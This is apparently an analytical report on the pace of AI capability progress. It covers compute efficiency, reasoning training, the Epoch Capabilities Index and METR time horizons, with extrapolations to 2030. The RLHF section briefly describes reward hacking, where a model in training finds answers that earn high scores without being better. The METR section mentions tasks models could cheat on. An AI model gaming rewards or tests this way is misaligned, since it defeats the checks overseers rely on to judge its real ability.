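One reason for the uncertainty is that the 2024 study treated all developers as equally skilled at any given date, although some have better methods than others. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated rate by as much as a factor of nine.

"Algorithmic" progress may mostly be better data. Beren Millidge makes this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to examples written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute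 that went into the teacher, which makes the small model look more efficient than it was.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection. It compares the transformer, the network design behind GPT models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, so its measured efficiency would rise as training runs got larger each year, even if nobody invented anything new.

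Extrapolating from these experiments, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's balance between parameters and text together produced 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way to large models. But if they are right, multiplying 4 by 3 partly double-counts, because some of the efficiency gain results from using more compute. OpenAI was already using transformers before GPT-3.5, so further gains from that switch would have required larger training runs.

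Several estimates put progress at roughly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times of six to eight months, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. However, the estimates don't all measure the same thing. One, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures progress in the cost of running models, which can differ from progress in the cost of training them. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

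The 144-fold figure also describes an industry trend, not OpenAI's models. If no company had released a model much larger than GPT-4 by early 2025, OpenAI's pretraining compute did not grow 16-fold between GPT-4 and o1. Efficiency better explains the releases in the middle of the period, such as the faster, cheaper GPT-4o. Competitors made similar gains. According to 80,000 Hours, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was about ten times as efficient as GPT-4, which came out nearly two years earlier. At a threefold improvement per year, a gain of about nine times would be expected.

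### Training on human ratings

OpenAI used human rankings to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that people find helpful.

RLHF explains why GPT-3.5 worked as a chatbot, but much less of the gain from GPT-3.5 to o1, because the GPT-3.5 model in ChatGPT already had this training, as did its successors. RLHF also isn't well suited to teaching mathematics, because raters can prefer a clear, confident answer that is wrong.

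When a scoring model replaces the raters, the model in training can also find answers that earn high scores without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it used scores for general helpfulness in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. For mathematics and code, it checked answers by rule instead of using a learned scoring model.

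### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Checking answers by rule is the central idea of reinforcement learning on reasoning. The training loop works as follows:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer software can check, such as a competition mathematics question.
2. It writes several solutions, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer.
3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it runs the code against a set of tests.
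4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that successful solutions become more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.
5. The loop starts again with new problems.

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions in every training step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million solutions. Each solution received a reward, r, for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The software then compared it with the other solutions to the same question:

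advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, all 16 have the right format, and a correct answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the software strongly reinforces the few correct solutions and mildly discourages the wrong ones. Other terms in the method limit how far the model can change in one step.

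The formula also helps explain why this kind of training didn't seem to work before 2023. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all have the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about which reasoning was better. This happens often when the steps are unreliable. The table below shows the chances for a 20-step problem, assuming that one mistake ruins the solution and mistakes are independent.

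| Reliability of each step | Chance that one solution is correct | Chance that at least one of 16 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 90% | 12% | 87% |
| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |

At 70%, only about one question in 80 would produce anything to reinforce, while at 90% most would. A modest improvement from pretraining could therefore turn a method that hardly worked into one that worked well. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a small model like GPT-2 but became valuable at the scale of GPT-4.

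A mistake in a real solution does less damage than the table implies, because a model can go back and correct it. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to split difficult steps into simpler ones. But OpenAI didn't publish the training recipe, and it hid the raw chains of reasoning from users.

DeepSeek published its method and models in January 2025. R1-Zero started from a pretrained model and received no worked solutions from humans after that. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, slightly above the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised this to 86.7%. The pretrained model could already solve some competition problems, so the training had successes to reinforce.

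R1-Zero learned to reason at greater length without direct instruction. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and the right format, yet its solutions grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly as it reconsidered earlier steps. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length late in training, both accuracy and length jumped.

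R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and it was weaker at writing and open-ended questions. To make the finished R1 more useful, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples and further training on general tasks. It also rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

R1 showed that a simple version of the method was enough to reach roughly o1's level in mathematics. According to 80,000 Hours, the reinforcement learning used only about $1 million of computing power. We can't tell from R1 exactly how OpenAI trained o1, which may have involved additional techniques. But the method depends on answers that software can check, which helps explain why o1 improved so much more at mathematics and programming than at personal writing.

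### Test-time compute and the two o1 plots

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two plots of the model's accuracy on the AIME. In one, accuracy rose with the amount of compute spent on reinforcement learning. In the other, it rose with test-time compute. Both plots had a logarithmic compute axis, and the points lay close to a straight line:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The constant b is the number of percentage points gained for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord used the charts and a later version with relative labels to work out that each axis covered about a hundredfold range. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. The slope for reinforcement learning was roughly half as steep, with accuracy rising from about 33% to 66% over the same hundredfold range.

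The table applies those slopes to a model that starts at 20%, using 30 points per tenfold increase in thinking and 15 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

| Target accuracy | Increase in test-time compute | Or increase in reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Each equal gain in score therefore requires multiplying spending by the same factor. If a model needs $1 of thinking per problem to reach 20%, it needs $10 to reach 50% and $100 to reach 80%. Going from 20% to 30% adds about $1.15 per problem, while going from 70% to 80% adds about $54.

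The slope for reinforcement learning appears to have held beyond o1. A later OpenAI chart plotted accuracy on another version of the AIME during the training of o1 and its successor, o3. Ord found that accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as the amount of reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. The slope for test-time compute is also common on other reasoning tests, though some models level off before reaching 80%. The straight line is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

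Although reinforcement learning has the shallower slope, it can be cheaper than longer reasoning, because a company pays for the training once but pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training cost by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, and gives the same benefit as using three times as many reasoning tokens on every question. This advantage lasts only while reinforcement learning is a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicts that growth in reinforcement learning compute will slow to about 4 times a year once it catches up.

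### How much did each cause contribute?

The evidence suggests that o1's advantage over GPT-4o did not come from a much larger training run. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) treats GPT-4o as o1's likely starting point and estimates that o1 most likely used less than 20% more training compute. Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond.

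That figure is rough, and it applies to one benchmark. Earlier GPT models also differed in their training methods, which distorts the curve. On about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined, reasoning models did essentially no better than their non-reasoning counterparts, so the equivalent gain in pretraining there was close to zero.

Separating the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking is harder. Epoch AI tried to do this by assuming that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It compared the older model's scores with the newer model's, with extended thinking off and on, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the benefit that Epoch credited to training may have come from longer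 answers.

Ord compared the same models at equal answer lengths and concluded that most of the gain came from longer thinking. In his example, reasoning training noticeably improved results at a fixed length, but its larger effect was to let the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Comparing at equal lengths seems the better way to separate the effects of training and longer thinking, although it still depends on the assumption about how Anthropic built the newer model.

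Even a precise split would not show that OpenAI could have achieved most of o1's gain without the reasoning training. Voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only about 4 points. Repeated attempts differ from one long chain of thought, but the result suggests that extra compute helped little until the model had learned to reason with it. The reasoning training probably depended on the stronger pretrained models that came before it.

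There is less evidence about the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In the 2024 study of language models up to 2023, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in loss to larger models and more data, and the rest to better algorithms. But the newest models in the pairs they compared were from 2021, and their method couldn't separate better data from better use of data. Making the same estimate for the jump to GPT-4 would require the parameter counts and amounts of training text for both models, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

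## Did progress keep the same pace after o1?

Progress sped up after o1, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier rose by about 31 points between o1's release in December 2024 and November 2026, slightly more than the 29.7 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1. Epoch AI puts the pace since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year. It is harder to say how long that pace will last, because several curves fit past scores almost equally well but give very different values for 2030.

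### From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The table lists OpenAI's main releases after o1. The scores up to GPT-5.5 Pro come from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's score comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of October 23.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | – |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 147.1 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 10 |
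| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 155.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.7 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | 169 | About 20 |

Scores rose 14.1 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, compared with 9.3 from GPT-4 to o1. The table probably overstates the pace of the last two steps, which look the fastest, because the Pro models use more test-time compute on each answer. The standard versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 score 1.8 and 3.0 points lower. From GPT-5 to the standard GPT-5.5, scores rose about 12 points a year.

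Epoch AI has also revised its score for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By late October, Astra's score was 169 and Fable 5.1's was 166. With Astra's original score, the last step in the table would be a rise of about 12 points a year instead of 20.

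OpenAI had the top score on all but 39 of the 539 days between the release of o1 and June 9, 2026. Google DeepMind led twice, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for about two weeks in spring 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro for about three weeks that fall. Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had matched its score by late October. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set the current record of 174, according to Epoch AI.

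GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. If those are the two in the title, GPT-6.2 Astra scores at least 169 on the ECI. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, allows a more precise comparison. It also combines many benchmarks but uses a different scale. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on that index, second only to Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis, 2026).

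The two indices differ on OpenAI's pace during 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was two months older, and 5 points below Fable 5.1. On the ECI, Astra was ahead of both. The choice of benchmarks may explain much of the difference. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the ECI limited to mathematics, but scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on one limited to software engineering.

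Costs fell quickly too. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task.

### GPT-4.5 and the limits of scale

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on February 27, 2025, was a larger model without reasoning training, so it is a rough test of how much a bigger pretraining run could still achieve. It scored 137.6, which was 8.8 points above GPT-4o and the highest that any model without reasoning training had reached. But it scored 5 points below o1, which was ten weeks older, and 4 points below o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

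DeepSeek's models show what reasoning training could add to an existing model. DeepSeek-R1 started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole process took only about 18% more training compute than V3. R1 scored 139.7, which is 6.6 points more than V3's 133.1 and three-quarters of the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

Larger pretraining runs were still raising scores. GPT-4.5 was 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning training, although better data and methods may account for some of that. Reasoning training was a cheaper way to raise scores at the time. The effects of the two are harder to separate in later releases because developers combine them. OpenAI, for example, credits work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

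### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI fitted a separate straight line to each kind of model. The line for reasoning models rises by 14.2 points a year. It is based on the 13 that set a record for their kind, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and all 13 are within 2.2 points of it. The line for models without reasoning training rises by 6.4 points a year and is based on 10 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

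The reasoning line also starts higher. On September 12, 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, it was at 137.3 and the other line was at 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

The newest record, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, is well above the reasoning line, which reaches 168 when extended to mid-November 2026. The score is about five months ahead of the line and at the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record, which runs from about 164 to 174. The November change of method probably explains little of the gap, since it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Epoch AI cautions that Fable 5.2 is "just one data point".

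### Testing eight curves on four measures

Two straight lines are only one way to describe a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight:

| Curve | How progress changes over time |
|---|---|
| Single line | The gain is the same every year |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models each have their own line |
| Line with a possible bend | The slope changes at most once, at a date the data determine |
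| Log-augmented line | The slope rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The slope rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Progress is proportional to time raised to a power greater than 1 |
| Exponential | The slope grows by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | The curve goes to infinity at a finite date |

The researchers fitted these curves to four measures of ability. The first was the ECI, and the second was the logarithm of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The third was the researchers' own index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

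They then tested how well each curve predicted scores it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with the scores of later models. They repeated this to the end of the series, adding one model to the fitting data each time. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months. Testing predictions is stricter than measuring fit to past scores, because a flexible curve can fit those scores closely and still predict badly.

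The reasoning split predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved about two to three times as fast. The conclusion held when the researchers prepared the data in other ways, such as using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

On WeirdML V2, a single linear trend gave the best predictions, with no sign of a speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

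The WeirdML result matters because the other three measures all lean heavily toward programming and mathematics, the fields that gain most from reasoning training. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may be less general than it appears from the headline numbers. The reasoning split also had an advantage over the other curves, because they used only dates and scores, while it also used information about which models had reasoning training.

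### Why other curves fit nearly as well

For each of the three measures that sped up, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split. Epoch AI checked this by dropping one observation, or one short block of dates, at a time and ranking the curves again. It counted a curve among the best-performing if it ranked above the overall best curve in at least 5% of these reruns. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

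Six months is too short to tell a straight trend from one that bends upward. Suppose a line and a quadratic have the same height and slope today, and the quadratic term is 2.5 points per year squared. After six months, the quadratic is only 0.6 points higher, while Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent models extend about 3 points either way. The gap grows to 51 points after four and a half years.

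That bend is close to the one in the actual data. Fitting a quadratic to the 18 models that set an overall ECI record, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, gives:

ECI = 145.3 + 15.7u + 2.5u²

Here u is the time in years since late May 2025. The quadratic is typically off by about 2 points on those 18 scores, while Epoch AI's reasoning line is off by about 1 on its 13 models. But the quadratic was closer on the two most recent records, neither of which was used to fit it. It gives 169.3 for early September 2026 and 173.5 for November 9, almost exactly the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The reasoning line gives about 165 and 168.

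Two good predictions are weak evidence, especially since the quadratic was nearly 2 points too high for Fable 5 in June. Still, the two predictions make it harder to assume that 14 points a year is the fastest pace worth considering.

### Why an earlier analysis found a break in April 2024

Before the eight-curve study, Epoch AI looked for a trend break using data from December 2021 to December 2025. It placed the break on April 8, 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The slope rose from 8.3 points per year before that date to 15.5 points per year after it.

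The early date is probably a result of the method. The researchers fitted two line segments that had to meet at the break, so the trend could change slope but not jump. They tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one with the smallest errors. If scores really jumped in September 2024, the fitted line has to steepen earlier to reach the higher level. Steepening in April puts it about 3 points higher by September 12 than the old slope would have, which is most of the 4.7-point jump between Epoch AI's two later lines.

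The date was also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The same method applied to METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024, with a smaller speed-up of 40%. The evidence for some change was stronger than the evidence for any particular date. Across 2,000 resampled versions of the ECI data, a line with a bend fit better than a straight line 90% of the time on one standard measure and about 80% of the time on another. But this analysis did not test any smoothly accelerating curve, so it could not establish that progress changed suddenly.

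The older data make it unclear how typical the slower pace of 6 points a year was. In the version of the index that includes models from before 2023, GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, scores 109.0, the first GPT-3.5 models score 118.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. From GLaM to GPT-4, the frontier rose by about 13 points a year, nearly as fast as it has since o1.

The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 alone spans 18 points. But if these early scores are roughly right, the 6-point line mostly reflects the pause that followed GPT-4. Its slope is lower because it starts at GPT-4, just after a large jump. The speedup in 2024 might then have been partly a return to an earlier pace, and 6 points a year would be a poor guide to how fast AI normally progresses without a new method.

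### Extending the lines to the end of 2030

Extending a straight line takes one multiplication. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on June 9, 2026, and the end of 2030 is 4.56 years after that date:

162.5 + 14 × 4.56 ≈ 226

162.5 + 6 × 4.56 ≈ 190

The faster pace adds 64 points, a little more than twice the gain from GPT-3.5 to o1. The slower pace adds 27 points, slightly less than that gain. The next table repeats the calculation starting from Claude Fable 5.2 and also includes a pace of 18 points a year, the top of the 90% interval in Epoch AI's earlier analysis.

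| Points per year | End of 2030, starting from Claude Fable 5 | End of 2030, starting from Claude Fable 5.2 | Gains of the GPT-3.5-to-o1 size, from Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 190 | 199 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 226 | 232 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 245 | 249 | 2.5 |

Starting the extrapolation from the latest record adds 6 points to the middle estimate. This may overstate the trend, because a record that is unusually high for its date raises every later value. Extending Epoch AI's fitted line, which doesn't depend on any single model, gives 227.

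The choice of curve matters far more than the starting point. The quadratic reaches about 312 by the end of 2030, when it would be rising by 44 points a year. Such a steep rise would require progress to keep accelerating for four more years. The data don't justify confidence in that, but the fit to past scores doesn't rule it out.

The 6-point estimate is also a weak forecast, because it describes models without reasoning training, which no longer set records. The frontier gained 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, which would have taken nearly two years at 6 points a year. Progress could slow to that pace if the gains from reinforcement learning run out, but that would be a sharp break from the current trend.

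A score of 232 is also hard to picture. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.2 per point, a gain of 58 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 109,000. If Fable 5.2 solved one problem in 10,000 on that benchmark, a model with a score of 232 would solve more than 90%. Researchers would need far harder benchmarks than today's to measure such a model. GPT-6 Astra already scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, two of the tests in OpenAI's announcement.

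### The projection to October 2028

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, made a shorter projection in late 2025. They fitted a single line to the frontier and found a gain of 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One of those units equals about 23.8 ECI points, so the pace was about 13 points a year (11 to 16). That is close to Epoch AI's later figure for reasoning models, although Ho and colleagues did not separate reasoning models from others.

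They projected a score of around 4.4 units by October 2028, or an ECI of about 192. They described the expected gain over three years as three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimated that a model at that level would have a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive because it did not consider what was driving the trend or whether that might slow down.

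So far, the frontier has moved faster than they projected. Their trend line is at about 166 in November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 is nearly 8 points above it, which puts it about seven months ahead. If the frontier rises 14 points a year from Fable 5.2, it would reach 192 in early 2028, about eight months before their date. It could slow to about 9 points a year, the pace between GPT-4 and o1, and still reach 192 by their date.

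## What does the growing length of tasks AI can complete imply for 2030?

If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months or faster, it will pass a full working year before the end of 2030. The length it will reach by then is very uncertain. A doubling time of seven months leads to about two working years by December 2030, and a doubling time of 4.3 months leads to more than 60. These figures are based on METR's time horizon, which measures ability in hours of skilled human work and is easier to picture than points on the ECI. But METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks, and every projection to 2030 has to start from those measurements.

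### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The current procedure, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, works as follows:

1. METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt.
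2. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a command line, attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The fitted curve is:

success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

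Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same logistic curve the ECI uses, but METR measures a task's difficulty by the time people need, whereas the ECI infers it from models' scores.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's launch figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.81 with natural logarithms. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 89% of 10-minute tasks, 26% of 8-hour tasks and 9% of 40-hour tasks.

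A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

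The people METR times on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project. Someone who already knew it would often be faster, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table combines three sets of measurements. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the test. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relayed it from the news site The Information.

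| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
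| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | – |

METR did not run GPT-3.5 on the January tasks because the model would have needed major changes to the software that connects it to tools. Extending the long-run trend back from GPT-4 gives a horizon of roughly one minute for the first GPT-3.5 models. The January comparison also lacks a figure for o1, but steady growth between GPT-4o and o3 would put its horizon at about 35 minutes.

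By those two rough estimates, the horizon doubled about five times in the nearly 33 months from GPT-3.5 to o1, then about six times in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra. Doublings came nearly twice as often in the second period, consistent with the faster rise of the ECI since the first reasoning models.

### Why the doubling time keeps changing

METR has published doubling times for two versions of its task set. The ranges are 95% intervals.

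| Models included | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The January version has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed the description or the estimated human time of 53 others. Many of the changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that a model could easily cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

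The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. The doubling time between those two models fell from about 172 days to about 151. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks METR uses.

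The figure for the whole record stayed at 196 days because METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones. METR also changed its testing software in January, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes with the old software and 5 minutes with the new.

Doubling times estimated over short periods are especially unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR later calculated a shorter doubling time of 109 days for all models since 2024 on the original tasks, because of a few strong models at the end of 2025.

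On March 3, 2026, METR also corrected an error that had affected its published horizons. The error was in regularization, a part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The doubling times in the table predate the correction.

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, the horizon now doubles about every 110 days. That is tenfold growth a year, the rate given in the full title of *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier post about the same trend.

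Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from measuring progress by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In that analysis, 30-minute tasks were not much harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

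GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both inside that flat range, and o1 was probably near its upper end. A modest gain in ability could therefore have produced a large jump in the horizon, which is a reason to distrust the 89-day figure. The flat range doesn't explain the pace of later models. The doubling time from o3's 2-hour horizon to GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon was about 117 days, and Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time from 30 minutes up to the longest tasks covered.

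### Projecting the horizon to December 2030

A simple projection needs only a starting value and a doubling time. Sixteen hours is a reasonable starting value for April 2026, since Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours two months earlier. December 2030 is 56 months later, so with a doubling time of T months the projected horizon is:

horizon = 16 hours × 2^(56/T)

A working year in the table is 2,000 hours. The 12-month row represents a sharp slowdown, and the other rows use rates that METR's data have supported at some point.

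| Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon in December 2030 | In working time | Date of a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.7 | 406 hours | 10 weeks | Early 2033 |
| 7 months | 8.0 | 4,096 hours | 2 years | May 2030 |
| 4.3 months | 13.0 | 133,000 hours | 67 years | October 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 15.6 | 770,000 hours | 385 years | May 2028 |

The horizons in December 2030 differ by a factor of about 1,900, but the dates in the last column differ by less than five years. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon therefore depend much less on the doubling time than forecasts of the horizon on a given date do.

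Even a single row's projection is very uncertain. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. With everything else the same, the projected task length is about 500 working years at 107 days and about 12 at 161 days.

The starting value matters less. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, or a little under four doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, this range moves the date when AI reaches any given horizon by about 16 months.

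GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon is about one working week, or 40 hours. By early September 2026, the four rates in the table would have raised a 16-hour horizon to about 21, 25, 34 and 39 hours, so the reported value is closest to the fastest rate. This is only weak support for that rate, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and "about a week" is a loose measurement. Still, there was no sign that the doubling time had lengthened to seven or twelve months.

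The ECI gives almost the same pace. The horizon doubles with about every 5 points gained on the ECI, so a rise of 14 points a year doubles the horizon every 4.3 months. The ECI's projected rise from 174 to 232 and a horizon of many working years are therefore largely the same forecast in different units. The horizon looks more dramatic because each fixed gain in points multiplies it. If the ECI rose 6 points a year, the horizon would double every 10 months.

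Ho and colleagues project slower growth, with a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. That is 680 hours if these are 40-hour weeks, which implies a doubling time of about 5.5 months from April 2026. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months instead, it would be about 2,000 hours by October 2028.

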